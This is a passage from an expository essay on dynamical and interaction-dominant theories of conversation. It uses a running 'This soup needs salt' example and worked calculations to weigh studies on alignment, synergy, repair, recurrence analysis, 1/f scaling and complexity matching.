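
Anna can learn only that she has touched something from a single vibration. To find out what it is, she has to work out how the vibrations depend on her own movements, for example by stopping to check whether the contact comes back. This counts against picturing her as a receiver who waits for a signal and decodes it, but information measures still apply, because the sequence of movements and vibrations reduces her uncertainty about what she is touching.

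The Tokyo pairs also had no code when they started, and some seem to have developed one. Froese and colleagues reproduce one pair's notes on all 15 trials. The first player wrote after the ninth trial that there had been something like turn-taking, and after the tenth, "It looks like we've established a way to communicate." In that tenth trial, the second player began to wonder whether the partner was only an object, and did not click. The first player apparently thought they had settled on a convention, but the second was still unsure of it.

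The players could tell each other very little. Each had to judge whether the other was there, and the answer didn't depend on what they did together. Joint action could help them discover that fact but couldn't create it, whereas the enactive account of conversation is about meanings that people create together.

Deschamps and colleagues asked 24 people to decide whether the objects they touched on the line were ones their partner could touch too. Their main results suggest that people became aware of sharing an object through the quality of their coordination around it. Because participants had to find out about something besides each other, the task is closer to conversation, in which people attend to something together and one of them can be wrong about what the other has in mind. But the experimenters determined which objects were shared when they set up the line, so here too the pair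 were discovering something already settled.

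## How does interaction-dominant pragmatics explain what speakers mean?

"This soup needs salt", said at a dinner table, may be a request or only a remark, and unlike in the touch-only experiments, nobody has decided the answer in advance. Several groups of researchers try to explain how people speak and respond in such cases without assuming a special mental device for working out what others mean. "Interaction-dominant pragmatics" is a convenient label for their work, not the name of an established school. It covers a theory of conversation based on the physics of complex systems, an account of words that grew out of theoretical biology, and a theory of dialogue as a joint organisation of two people. According to all three, speakers, words and situations change one another too much for a theory to treat them separately.

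### One remark, many responses

In *Pragmatic Choice in Conversation* (2012), the psychologists Raymond Gibbs and Guy Van Orden argue that most theories of pragmatics credit people with specialised knowledge that leads them to say certain things in certain situations, and that such theories mostly cannot explain why people's choices are both regular and variable. A rule such as "hint, don't demand" might explain why dinner guests hint, but not why the same guest hints on Monday and reaches across the table on Tuesday. Gibbs and Van Orden think such choices arise from the coupling between speakers and whatever they are trying to do by talking, rather than from a pragmatic module, a specialised part of the mind.

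Gibbs and Colston (2020), in *Pragmatics Always Matters*, use the example "This soup needs salt", which can imply "Pass me the salt". They point to decades of experiments in which context affected people's interpretation of a sentence very early, not only after they had decoded it. These results count against a separate, late stage of inference, though a fast module could also use context early. They also complain that researchers describe a hearer as having understood such a remark without explaining what understanding it involves, as if everyone reached the same "click of comprehension".

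Suppose Anna makes the remark to Ben. On this account, Ben usually passes the salt because the constraints are much the same at most tables. The speaker has a bowl of soup, the shaker is near one person, and both have sat through hundreds of meals at which people hinted. Other constraints differ, so Ben may apologise if he cooked the soup, or laugh if he and Anna have joked about his cooking for years. Gibbs and Colston list occupation, personality, working memory and social relationships among the factors known to affect how people understand figurative language. They reject treating such differences as noise around a normal response. If half of a group take one second to grasp a remark and half take three, nobody takes the average time of two seconds.

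However, at least one rival, Clark's inferential account, allows for variation. In 1979 he reported five experiments in which callers telephoned 950 local merchants with various questions. A merchant who hears "Could you tell me what time you close?" can say "Yes, at six" or just "Six". Clark explained such differences by supposing that people decide, for partly separate reasons, whether to respond to the literal question and whether to respond to the request.

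### A pile of sand

To explain how regularity and variation fit together, Gibbs and Van Orden borrow the idea of *self-organised criticality* from physics. Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced it in 1987 with a model of a sandpile. A small example uses a table divided into nine squares, three by three. When a square holds four grains it topples, sending one grain to each neighbouring square, or off the table at an edge. If every square holds three grains and one more lands in the middle, the middle square topples. This makes the four squares beside it topple, which makes the four corners topple and the middle topple again. After ten topplings, twelve grains have left the table. If another grain then lands in the middle, nothing moves, because that square is empty.

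The effect of a grain therefore depends on what earlier grains have done. On a large table with grains landing at random, the pile settles into a state in which most grains do little and a few start avalanches of almost any size. Physicists call this state critical. It is self-organised because nobody has to adjust anything to produce it, whereas in the finger-wagging experiments someone had to raise the speed.

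Gibbs and Van Orden suggest that a history of utterances and small details of the situation may similarly "directly specify" what someone says, without a separate step of consulting a rule. Anna might be poised between asking, hinting and eating her soup as it is, and Ben's glance at the shaker might tip her into hinting. After an evening of complaints about the food, the same glance might make her keep quiet. A reading group noted in *Article for October* that the idea is meant to explain how common ground, the knowledge people share, affects what they say. *No need for instinct* (2012) makes a related argument against the linguist Daniel Everett, who traces language to an "interactional instinct". It argues that such an instinct doesn't adequately explain why everyday speech is both regular and variable, and proposes self-organisation instead.

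What people do with words clearly depends on their history. *Origins of Order in Cognitive Activity* (Hollis, Kloos and Van Orden, 2009) describes an experiment by Frederic Bartlett in which British students read a Native American story twice and reinterpreted parts of it when they retold it, anywhere from fifteen minutes to years later. The sandpile model goes much further than the influence of history by defining a grain, a threshold and what happens when a square crosses it. A theory of conversation would have to specify what builds up as people talk and how much of it makes someone speak. Otherwise, an observer can call any surprising reply an avalanche afterwards.

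### Words that steer what is already happening

The word "salt" hardly changes during a meal. Raczaszek-Leonardi, in *Language as a system of replicable constraints*, explains the role of such stable forms with ideas from the physicist Howard Pattee, who asked how living matter can hold information. A gene obeys the laws of chemistry like any other molecule, but those laws don't explain why its parts come in a particular order. They come in that order because it had effects that helped earlier organisms survive. The gene steers chemical processes that have their own tendencies, rather than containing a picture of the organism. This is why a small amount of genetic information can control the growth of something so complicated.

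Pattee calls a structure of this kind a symbol. It is a physical thing that can be copied, and selection has kept it because of how it constrains faster processes. Raczaszek-Leonardi thinks words are symbols in this sense. The form "salt" passes from speaker to speaker and changes over generations, while the behaviour it channels lasts seconds. When Ben hears the word, he is already eating, watching Anna and sitting near the shaker, and these circumstances account for much of what he does next. Words can constrain behaviour loosely or tightly. "Could you?" with a glance at the shaker depends almost entirely on the situation, while a printed recipe depends on it much less.

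This differs from the code model, in which a word stands for a meaning that speaker and hearer have both stored. The effect of a constraint depends on what it constrains. Raczaszek-Leonardi still allows for codes, but she insists on separating coding from meaning. She compares natural language to symbols in the wild, and formal languages, such as those of logic, to tame symbols, whose users have deliberately removed the influence of the surroundings.

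A constraint can still be measured in bits. Suppose Ben is equally likely to do any of eight things next, and Anna's remark leaves two of them, still equally likely. Uncertainty about his behaviour falls from log₂ 8 = 3 bits to log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so the remark provides two bits of information. Raczaszek-Leonardi, like Shannon, adds that this number doesn't show what the remark means. Her account therefore doesn't refute the descriptive claim.

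### How words come loose from the situation

It is harder to see what words constrain when Anna talks about something absent, such as her late landlord, than when someone says "salt" with a shaker on the table. Raczaszek-Leonardi treats this as an unsolved problem in *What Dynamic Approaches Have Taught Us About Cognition*, part of a 2025 exchange in *Topics in Cognitive Science* about the dynamical hypothesis three decades on. She argues that neither the information-processing approach nor the dynamical one explains how people's ability to think symbolically could grow out of their continuous interaction with their surroundings. She recommends keeping two complementary descriptions, one of physical processes and one of the constraints that history has left on them, and concedes that the details still need to be worked out.

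She had earlier proposed a partial answer with the anthropologist Terrence Deacon and others. They describe a stage in infancy at which words become "ungrounded", because a word's relations to other words begin to guide how the child uses it, as its tie to the situation did before. Deacon bases this on Charles Peirce's distinction between icons, which resemble what they stand for, indexes, which are connected to it, and symbols. A drawing of a salt shaker is an icon and the rattle of one is an index. A toddler may first learn "salt" as a sound that goes with the shaker. Later the child can answer "What do people put on chips?" with no salt in sight, by using the relation between "chips" and "salt".

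Gregoromichelaki and Mills (2025), in *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*, accept that slow-changing forms channel fast interaction, but argue that spoken forms are less stable than this suggests, since conversation partners adapt them and even develop new ones within a single exchange. They reject Deacon's ladder from icons to symbols because human interaction never contains a pure icon or a pure index for symbols to build on. They also think that separating a sign from its object brings back the old puzzle of how to connect the two. They instead treat words as *affordances*, or opportunities for action, much as a handle is an opportunity to pull, and hold that speakers learn to anticipate what each word makes possible next.

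They support this with large language models, which acquire conceptual abilities from text without anyone first linking the words to objects. This is good evidence that no separate grounding step is needed. But the models are awkward for dynamical theories because they learned from finished texts and not by interacting with people as a child does, although the people who wrote those texts had learned that way.

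In *Ecological meaning, linguistic meaning, and interactivity*, Steffensen and Harvey doubt that words ever become detached from the situations in which people speak them. They argue that theorists arrive at the properties of symbols by generalising over the experience of many speakers, and that no single act of speaking has those properties. People are so sensitive to patterns of sound that they can match what they do now to patterns in a whole population. This may be right about what linguists describe, but a change in how theorists describe speech can't explain how the toddler becomes able to talk about absent salt.

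### Two people as one organisation

When two people carry a sofa downstairs and one stumbles, the other takes more of the weight. Movement researchers call this a *synergy*, a temporary organisation whose parts complement and compensate for one another in serving a task. Fusaroli, Raczaszek-Leonardi and Tylén extended the idea to conversation in *Dialog as interpersonal synergy* (2013). They criticise the interactive alignment model, which holds that as partners' ways of speaking grow more alike, so do their mental models of the situation. That model relies on priming within each individual, in which hearing a word or sentence structure makes it easier to use.

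According to the synergy theory, good dialogue needs contributions that differ and fit together, and which ones fit depends on the task. If Anna says "This soup needs salt" and Ben replies "This soup needs salt", they are perfectly aligned, but Ben's reply doesn't help them fix the soup. *Investigating Conversational Dynamics* (Fusaroli and Tylén 2015) later compared how well alignment and synergy predict the success of pairs working together.

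The theory explains regularity and variation more concretely than the sandpile does. A synergy keeps its result steady by letting its parts vary. The salt reaches Anna whether Ben passes it, asks someone nearer to pass it, or fetches it from the kitchen. Anna can leave her request unfinished because Ben will supply the rest, and if he doesn't, she says more. What she has to say therefore depends on him.

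Fusaroli, Raczaszek-Leonardi and Tylén conclude that researchers cannot reduce such processes to individual minds and must also study the pair. But compensation alone doesn't establish this. If Anna and Ben each want the salt to reach her, and each watches what the other does, they will make up for each other's lapses even if every step is taken by one or the other. Someone who knew both people's habits might still be able to calculate the outcome, as with the two pedestrians in the corridor.

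### One request, four explanations

Suppose Anna makes her remark while the shaker stands next to Ben, and consider how different theories explain his taking it as a request.

In Clark's analysis, which uses Grice's terms, Anna means two things. She asserts that the soup needs salt, and by asserting it she asks Ben to pass some. Ben works out the request from the assertion, reasoning that she wouldn't tell him about her soup unless she wanted something done about it, and that he has the salt. The analysis is distinctive in making the request depend on her intention. If she was muttering to herself, she asked for nothing, even if it was sensible of Ben to pass the salt.

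The Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns this kind of reasoning into probabilities. It describes an imaginary literal listener L₀, a speaker S₁ who chooses words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener L₁ who reasons about the speaker:

L₀(m | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(m) P(m)

S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(α[log L₀(m | u) − C(u)])

L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) P(m)

Here u is an utterance and m a possible meaning. P(m) is how likely m was before the utterance, and ⟦u⟧(m) is 1 if the words literally fit m and 0 if not. C(u) is the cost of u, and α reflects how consistently the speaker picks the best option. The sign ∝ means the results are scaled to add up to 1.

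In the soup example, suppose Anna is equally likely to want the salt or to be merely commenting, and set α = 1. Her remark fits both meanings and has a cost C of 0. "Please pass the salt" fits only if she wants the salt. Its cost is 0 among friends but 2.08 at a formal dinner, where it would seem rude. "It needs salt, but don't get up" fits only if she is commenting, and has a cost of 0.69 because it is long. The speaker's weight for each utterance is L₀ × e^(−C). For Anna's remark this is 0.5 whichever she means. When she wants the salt, the direct request has a weight of 1 among friends and 0.125 at the formal dinner. When she is commenting, the longer comment has a weight of 0.5.

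| | Among friends | Formal dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who wants salt makes the remark | 0.5 / 1.5 = 33% | 0.5 / 0.625 = 80% |
| Someone merely commenting makes the remark | 0.5 / 1 = 50% | 0.5 / 1 = 50% |
| The remark is a request | 40% | 62% |

The model predicts how much more likely the same words are to be a request when asking outright would be rude. This prediction depends on what else the speaker could have said. The modeller has to supply those alternatives and a penalty for using each, and both are invented in this example.

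Clark's later work centres on *common ground*, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people take themselves to share. Suppose Anna's doctor has told her to avoid salt. If she and Ben both know this, and each knows that the other knows, her remark is a joke or a complaint. But suppose Ben heard it from her sister, and Anna doesn't know that he knows. If common ground determines what she means, he should still understand her as asking for the salt, though he may hesitate to pass it. In the Rational Speech Act model, his private knowledge could make the request less probable. The experimental evidence is mixed. Boaz Keysar and colleagues found in 2000 that listeners following instructions sometimes reached for objects they knew the speaker could not see, while other researchers have found that shared knowledge affects listeners from the start.

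On the interaction-dominant account, Ben is more or less ready to pass the salt, apologise or laugh, and the whole situation tips him towards one of these responses without his first working out Anna's intention from her sentence. The account therefore predicts that details with no bearing on what Anna wants will change how he takes her remark, not only how quickly he responds. Such details include whether his hand is already beside the shaker and whether the last few remarks all led to someone passing something. It also predicts that the effects of these details won't simply add up. If Anna had not decided whether she was asking for the salt, Ben's response may help to settle what she meant, which none of the other accounts requires.

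These contrasts come from armchair work, which Clark and Bangerter (2004) distinguish from laboratory and field work in *Changing ideas about reference*. Testing them experimentally requires predictions precise enough to be shown wrong.

### The missing model

Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, Han van der Maas and Simon Farrell made this their main objection to the complex-systems approach in *Abstract concepts require concrete models* (2012), published in the same issue of *Topics in Cognitive Science* as Gibbs and Van Orden's article. They argued that more than fifteen years of work had produced statistical analyses of doubtful relevance and no concrete insights into how people think, decide and act. Without formal models, they warned, the approach risks becoming "a philosophical exercise in futility". The objection applies to the soup example. Everyone agrees that context constrains what people say,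 so a theory limited to this claim predicts very little. Beer, himself a dynamicist, similarly called the bare idea of a dynamical system too weak to be a theory.

Gregoromichelaki and Mills think Beer is too cautious. They argue that reality consists of processes at every level, so cognition must be dynamical too. Even if that is true, it doesn't predict what Ben will do. Kuś and Wójtowicz (2024), in *Explanation versus Understanding*, defend dynamical mathematics more modestly, arguing that it can suggest new ideas and useful concepts and make toy models possible, apart from any explanations it provides. This would justify keeping the dynamical vocabulary, but not the claim that it has replaced inference.

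The best reply is to write explicit models, and dynamical theorists have done so for smaller problems. Sabinasz, Schöner and Richter (2024) built a model from interacting populations of simulated neurons. It can represent phrases nested inside other phrases and connect them to what they describe. In 1994 Betty Tuller, Kelso and colleagues played people an "s" and an "ay" with a silent gap between them. People heard "say" when the gap was short and "stay" when it was long. When the gap grew or shrank step by step, many went on hearing the word they had started with, an effect called hysteresis. Tuller and colleagues modelled this as a landscape with two valleys, like the one for wagging fingers.

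A version of their equation can show what a model of Ben might look like:

dx/dt = k + x − x³.

Let x be positive when Ben treats the remark as a request and negative when he treats it as a comment, and let k be the overall push from the situation. If k = 0, x settles at 1 or −1, depending on where it starts. If k = 0.3, the situation favours a request, but if Ben has been hearing complaints all evening, he can still settle at about −0.79 and treat the remark as another complaint. Above about 0.385, the negative attractor vanishes, and he will pass the salt whatever came before. The model therefore yields regular behaviour when the situation is clear and variable, history-dependent behaviour when it is not. It also predicts that Ben will switch to hearing requests at k = 0.385 as the hints grow stronger, but will not switch back until k = −0.385 as they weaken. This can be tested against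 a fixed rule, which would make him switch at the same point in both directions.

Even so, the model is not interaction-dominant, because it covers only Ben and lumps the shaker, Anna's tone and their friendship into a single sum, k. A model of the pair would give Anna her own variable and couple it to Ben's, so that his reaching for the salt could tip an undecided Anna into having asked for it. Someone would then have to measure both variables in a real conversation.

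Inferential theorists have also modelled history. Hawkins, Frank and colleagues published a probabilistic model in which people learn how a particular partner uses words and carry some of this over to new partners. In such a model, Ben would also be slow to change his mind after an evening of complaints, so a lasting effect of earlier remarks would not by itself favour the dynamical model. The two approaches differ over whether Anna's and Ben's separate beliefs and habits, including what each has learned about the other, are enough to predict what they do together.

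## Do measurements of real conversations support interaction dominance?

To test whether a conversation is more than the sum of its speakers' contributions, researchers need a measure and something to compare it with. Many start from the interactive alignment model, which Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed in 2004 and which synergy theorists criticise. In this model, partners automatically prime each other at six levels, from speech sounds to their understanding of the situation, and a match at one level encourages matches at the others.

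The model needs only two individuals and the effect each has on the other. It predicts that partners will copy each other a lot, and that pairs who copy more will understand each other better. The synergy theory instead predicts that successful partners will do different things that fit together.

### Do partners copy each other's grammar?

The best evidence for priming between people comes from experiments by Holly Branigan and colleagues, in which two people took turns describing pictures, one of them secretly following a script. A picture could be described as "the girl giving the book to the boy" or "the girl giving the boy the book". When the scripted partner used one structure, the participant was more likely to use it for the next picture, even with a different verb. But participants could say only their description or "Please repeat", so the exchanges barely resembled real conversation.

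Healey, Purver and Howes (2014), in *Divergence in Dialogue*, looked for the same effect in two collections of everyday British talk. The first had 6,616 turns by 92 people, with the grammar marked up by hand, and the second had 95,169 turns by 2,020 people, with the grammar marked up by computer. They compared each turn with the other person's five previous turns and scored the share of grammatical structures in common from 0 to 1.

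Any two English speakers share some structures by chance, so the researchers also built fake conversations by keeping one person's turns in order and replacing the partner's with turns drawn at random from the rest of the collection. In one, a speaker complains that the phone is constantly engaged, and the reply is a question about Forster's work.

People repeated the structures of the turn they were answering less than the fake partners did. The difference was 0.024 in the smaller collection and 0.011 in the larger, and it shrank for turns further back. People also didn't repeat their own structures more than chance predicts. In a separate study of recorded dialogue, Grimm also found fewer matches between adults' adjacent turns than expected by chance.

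The differences are small, and Healey and colleagues calculated them after allowing for shared words, which bring shared grammar with them. They therefore found that people who reuse a partner's words tend to put them into new structures. For example, one speaker mentions that it is "Eileen's anniversary as well today", and the other answers "Oh bugger Eileen!" Earlier researchers had found more grammatical copying than expected by chance when people described a route face to face, and less when they discussed set topics by telephone, so the amount of copying seems to depend on what people are doing.

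These results are strong evidence against automatic copying as the main mechanism of conversation. They are much weaker evidence for interaction dominance, because any theory in which people respond to what others say would predict the same results. Answering a question, disagreeing or joking usually requires a different sentence from the one just heard.

### Stopping to sort things out

Listeners sometimes respond by showing that they didn't follow. In 2015, Mark Dingemanse, Nick Enfield and colleagues compared informal conversations in twelve languages and found that listeners interrupted the conversation to deal with such trouble about once every 1.4 minutes. In every language, listeners signalled trouble in general ("Huh?"), asked about one part ("Who?") or offered an interpretation for the speaker to confirm ("You mean her sister?"). They tended to choose the most specific of the three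 that they could.

A specific question takes the listener more effort than "Huh?" but saves the speaker from repeating everything, so Dingemanse and colleagues concluded that asking specific questions keeps the pair's combined effort low. In a 2024 review, Dingemanse and Enfield described repair as part of what makes language flexible and resilient.

The frequency of repair supports the enactivists' claim that misunderstanding is a normal part of conversation. Misunderstanding may be even more common than repair, since repair happens only when a listener notices trouble and thinks it worth fixing. But a listener who asks "Who?" assumes the speaker had someone in mind, and the repair succeeds when the listener knows who it was. At least in these cases, people apply a standard close to the constitutive claim, that success consists in the hearer getting what the speaker had in mind. A pair can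 also keep its joint effort low without being an inseparable unit, if each person is considerate.

### Counting repeated patterns

Copying and repair happen at identifiable moments, but a routine that two people share can recur at any point in a conversation. Many researchers look for such routines with *recurrence analysis*, which starts with a grid. Suppose Anna and Ben are deciding which of two pictures was the odd one out. Anna says "I saw nothing so we take yours" and Ben says "I saw nothing but take yours". Anna's words label the rows, Ben's label the columns, and a dot marks each cell where the two words match.

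| | I | saw | nothing | but | take | yours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **I** | ● | | | | | |
| **saw** | | ● | | | | |
| **nothing** | | | ● | | | |
| **so** | | | | | | |
| **we** | | | | | | |
| **take** | | | | | ● | |
| **yours** | | | | | | ● |

A run of words that both people say in the same order appears as a diagonal line. Here there is one line of three dots and one of two. Two numbers summarise them. The average line length, L, is (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. The entropy of the line lengths, ENTR, is Shannon's measure applied to how varied the lengths are. Half the lines have length 3 and half have length 2, so

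ENTR = −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

If both lines had the same length, ENTR would be 0. A high L means people reuse long stretches, and a high ENTR means they reuse stretches of many different lengths, from single words to whole sentences.

### Alignment against synergy

Fusaroli and Tylén used this method to compare the two theories on the same conversations. They had about 20 hours of video of 16 pairs of Danish speakers. Each pair sat in a darkened room, each person with a screen, and saw two displays of six striped patches for 85 milliseconds each. One patch in one of the displays had slightly stronger contrast, and each person privately pressed a button to say which display it was in. If they disagreed, they talked for as long as they liked and chose together. Over an average of 92 decisions per pair, the researchers measured how well each person and each pair detected differences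 in contrast. They divided the pair's sensitivity by that of its better member to get a *collective benefit*, which is above 1 when the pair did better together than its better member did alone.

They then ran recurrence analysis on the words, the pitch of the voice and the rhythm of speech and pauses, in three ways:

- For *alignment*, they compared one person's speech with the other's, as in the grid above.
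- For *synergy*, they joined both people's speech into one sequence, ignoring who was speaking, and compared that sequence with itself.
- For *self-consistency*, they compared one person's speech with itself. This was the baseline, in case good pairs simply contained people who spoke in a regular way.

One well-performing pair shows why the synergy measure might detect something the others miss. In a late round, one partner says "down the left corner" and the other says "yes". In the next round they swap roles, with "up in the left corner" and then "yes". In the joint sequence, "the left corner, yes" recurs as a single line of four words. The alignment measure detects only the three words that one person repeated from the other, so it misses their connection with "yes". Early on, the pair had talked at much greater length about who had seen what. By these later rounds, they had worked out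 a routine in which one states a view and the other accepts it, and either can play either part.

The table shows how well each measure predicted collective benefit. The figures are adjusted R², the share of the variation between pairs that the predictors account for, reduced to allow for the number of predictors. Adjusted R² can be negative when the predictors account for little or none of the variation.

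| | Alignment | Synergy | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Pitch | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| Speech and pauses | −0.12 | 0.31 | −0.11 |
| All together | 0.30 | 0.65 | −0.34 |

Self-consistency predicted nothing. Synergy was a better predictor than alignment for words and rhythm, and the two were tied for pitch. When Fusaroli and Tylén combined all the measures, only synergy gave a statistically significant result. They also used a program to select the best predictors from all 18, which resulted in a model with three synergy measures and an adjusted R² of 0.92. Adding alignment measures did not improve the prediction.

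That last figure needs some caution, because there were only 16 pairs. If 18 measures were unrelated to performance and to one another, the best of them would still typically correlate with performance at about 0.5. Three measures chosen because they fit these pairs will probably fit new pairs less well.

A more serious problem is that the synergy measure contains the other two. If Anna's and Ben's sentences above are joined into one sequence of thirteen words, comparing it with itself gives the same two lines, of three words and two, and therefore the same L and ENTR. The joint sequence includes every match between partners and every match within one person's speech, as well as patterns that run across turns, so alignment will naturally have little to add. To show that the patterns across turns account for the result, the researchers would have to count them separately.

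The shared routine also doesn't show whether the pair's behaviour is the sum of separable parts. Each person may have learned a habit, such as "if my partner sounds sure, say yes", and two such habits would produce the recurring pattern. Fusaroli and Tylén say that their results support synergy mainly as the more informative level of description, and that only further experiments can show whether synergy helps pairs to coordinate or is a by-product of coordinating well.

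In an earlier analysis of the same conversations, Fusaroli and colleagues (2012) found that pairs did better when they converged on shared expressions of confidence. If one person says "I'm almost sure" and the other says "I think", it is hard to tell who should decide. But pairs that matched each other's words indiscriminately did worse. These results fit the idea that the task determines which kinds of matching are useful. They also fit the code model quite well, since a shared scale of confidence is a small code that two people build and use to send each other information.

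### What a shuffled partner can rule out

The results of all these studies depend on the choice of baseline. Fusaroli and Tylén compared real conversations with versions in which they had scrambled the order of the words, pitches and pauses. The real conversations had longer and more varied patterns on every measure, but so did each person's speech taken alone. Scrambling destroys grammar, so a person reading a novel aloud would also produce longer and more varied patterns than a scrambled version of the reading.

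A stricter control, the *shuffled-partner* control, pairs one person's record with that of someone from a different conversation, so both records keep their internal order. Fusaroli and Tylén avoided it because turns from different conversations have different lengths, which breaks the assumptions of recurrence analysis. They also cited simulations in which scrambling gave the higher baseline. Healey and colleagues used a version of the shuffled-partner control with random turns.

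If real partners match better than shuffled ones, the difference can't come merely from speaking the same language or following the same instructions. It can still come from circumstances that only the real partners share. For example, two neighbours' umbrella use matches better than that of strangers in different towns because the neighbours get the same rain. People in conversation likewise share a topic, a room and any interruptions. One-way influence can also produce the difference, since a person who adapts to a recording will match that recording better than another one. Even when the influence does run in both directions, it may still be the sum of what each person does.

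### Fluctuations on every timescale

Some dynamical theorists have looked for interaction dominance in the statistics of behaviour, regardless of its content. In 2003, Van Orden, John Holden and Michael Turvey asked ten people to respond to a signal as fast as they could, and twenty people to read words aloud, about a thousand times each. They analysed how the response times drifted over the trials. A series of response times can be broken down into slow waves, which rise and fall over hundreds of trials, and faster ones. In *white noise*, response times are uncorrelated from one trial to the next, and waves of all frequencies have equal power. In *1/f scaling*, a wave's power is proportional to 1/f^α, where f is its frequency and α is around 1, so slower waves have more power and no single timescale stands out.

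1/f scaling means the correlation between trials fades very slowly as they get further apart. Suppose neighbouring trials correlate at 0.5. In an ordinary short-memory process, the correlation halves with each further trial and is 0.001 after ten. With a long-memory law such as 0.5/√k, where k is the number of trials apart, it is still 0.16 after ten trials and 0.05 after a hundred.

Van Orden, Holden and Turvey (2005), defending this work, argued that such scaling may be expected if the behaviour of living beings organises itself. If the parts of a system change one another, fast variation should be linked to slow variation, and 1/f scaling looked like such a link. They also took the scaling as a sign of self-organised criticality, the state that the sandpile settles into.

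Wagenmakers, Farrell and Ratcliff, in *Human Cognition and a Pile of Sand*, reanalysed the data and disagreed with Van Orden and colleagues, who had fitted a straight line to the spectrum. That method assumes 1/f scaling rather than testing for it. Wagenmakers and colleagues instead fitted 18 models to each person's data, nine with short memory and nine with long memory. They scored the models by two methods, one of which penalises complexity more heavily, and gave each model a share of the support, with shares adding up to 1. For the reaction times, the best model was a long-memory one by one method, with a share of only 0.16, and a short-memory one by the other, with 0.22. The word-reading data favoured long memory more clearly. By the stricter method, the best long-memory model had a share of 0.47 and the best short-memory model had 0.21.

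They also argued that 1/f scaling would prove little even if it were beyond doubt, because the economist Clive Granger had shown in 1980 that adding up many independent short-memory processes can produce it. Take three equally strong processes in which the correlation from one trial to the next is 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. The correlation of their sum, k trials apart, is

(0.5ᵏ + 0.9ᵏ + 0.99ᵏ)/3.

The autocorrelation of the summed series is 0.80 at a lag of one trial, 0.42 at ten and 0.12 at a hundred. For a single short-memory process that starts at 0.80, it falls to 0.10 at ten trials and almost zero at a hundred. The three processes never affect one another, so their sum is component-dominant by definition, yet the sum looks increasingly like a long-memory process as more are added. A person who changes strategy now and then during an experiment can produce a similar pattern.

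The reverse inference, from a sandpile model to 1/f scaling, is no safer. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that in one standard sandpile model the total mass of the pile shows 1/f scaling if new grains land along the edges but not if they land in the interior. Deriving the scaling from the sandpile therefore requires saying what the grains are in a human mind and where they land. This example is the strongest support for the later complaint in *Abstract concepts require concrete models* that the approach lacks formal models.

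### Complexity matching

These response times came from people working alone. Abney, Paxton and colleagues (2014) extended the idea to conversation in *Complexity Matching in Dyadic Conversation*. They started from a result in statistical physics that two complex systems exchange the most information when their activity follows similar power laws. They then asked whether conversation partners become alike in this way, which they called *complexity matching*.

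Fourteen pairs of students who didn't know each other had two ten-minute conversations. One was a friendly chat about films, music or other media they both liked. The other was an argument about a subject, such as the death penalty, on which they held strong and opposite opinions. Each student wore a microphone, and the researchers noted each time a person's voice started after a break, which happened about 760 times per person in each conversation.

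Such moments come in clusters, with bursts of syllables inside phrases and phrases inside turns. To measure the clustering, Abney and colleagues cut each recording into windows of length T and counted the onsets, N, in each. They then calculated

A(T) = ⟨d²⟩ / (2⟨N⟩),

where d is the difference between the counts in neighbouring windows and the angle brackets mean an average. Counts of 2, 2, 2, 2 give 0, because the rhythm is perfectly even. Counts of 4, 0, 4, 0 give 16/(2 × 2) = 4. Onsets at random moments give about 1. They repeated this for windows from 0.16 to 41 seconds and got a curve for each speaker, which rose roughly as a power of T. Partners match if their curves are close together.

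The baseline compared each person with people who had taken part in the same kind of conversation with someone else. In friendly conversations, real partners scored 11.9 for similarity and these shuffled partners scored 9.8. In arguments, there was no difference. People took turns more strictly in arguments than in friendly conversations, so one person being silent while the other spoke does not alone explain the matching in friendly conversations.

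The evidence is weak. The difference in friendly conversations was significant only in a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.07. Friendly pairs chose a topic both partners liked, so partners may have matched because the topic made both lively or both slow. The theory from physics also requires the gaps between onsets to follow a power law, but Abney and colleagues report in a footnote that a lognormal curve fit them better.

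Fusaroli, Abney and colleagues (2013), in *Conversation, Coupling and Complexity*, found that complexity matching went with better performance in a joint visual task like the Danish one. Abney (2016), in *The Complexity Matching Hypothesis for Human Communication*, used day-long recordings of infants and their caregivers. Infants' sounds formed layered clusters from the second week of life, and the degree of matching changed over the next two years. Arellano Veliz (2025), in *Beyond words*, measured speech coordination directly and found that people whose speech was better coordinated generally liked their partner more and were keener to meet again. This held especially for extraverts, while introverts seemed to value a slower exchange. Agreeable people coordinated less when the conversation was an argument. The effect of coordination on a pair therefore depends partly on who is in it.

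### Scaling in touch-only encounters

The clearest evidence for interaction dominance would be a pattern that appears in two people's joint behavior but not in either person alone. *Quantifying long-range correlations and 1/f patterns in a minimal experiment* (Bedia, Aguilera and colleagues, 2014) reports such a pattern in a version of the perceptual-crossing task. Thirteen people aged 16 to 19 played ten 40-second rounds against one opponent at a time: another person, a program that swung back and forth, or a "shadow" that repeated the player's own movements 0.4 seconds later and 125 pixels away.

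Bedia and colleagues compared the scaling exponent, β, across the three opponents. A β of 0 indicates white noise, 1 indicates 1/f scaling, and 2 indicates a slow drift. For the relative velocity of the two cursors, the rate at which the players approached or moved apart, β was about 1.5 against the swinging program, a little above 0 against the shadow, and close to 1 between two people. The players' individual velocities did not distinguish the three opponents. Bedia and colleagues concluded that 1/f scaling arises in the space the two people share and does not reduce to either person's movements. They accepted that 1/f scaling alone doesn't establish interaction dominance, and added a second measure of how timescales affect one another, which was highest between two people.

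But much of the difference follows from how the programs work. If the player's velocity is v(t), the shadow's is v(t − 0.4), and the relative velocity is v(t) − v(t − 0.4). Subtracting a delayed copy removes most of the slow movements, because they hardly change in 0.4 seconds. The subtraction multiplies the power of a wave of frequency f by 4 sin²(0.4πf). A movement that repeats every ten seconds keeps 6% of its power, while one that repeats every 0.8 seconds ends up with four times its original power. Because 1/f scaling requires strong slow waves, relative velocity against a shadow would have a low β even if the player ignored the shadow. The swinging program likewise affects the relative velocity, by adding its own regular rhythm.

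Two people don't cancel each other's slow movements in this way, whether they interact or not. The relevant comparison is between pairs who played each other and shuffled pairs, whose members played in different rounds. Bedia and colleagues compared human pairs only with the programs, so their β of about 1 may be what any two people's movements produce.

### Interaction needs things that interact

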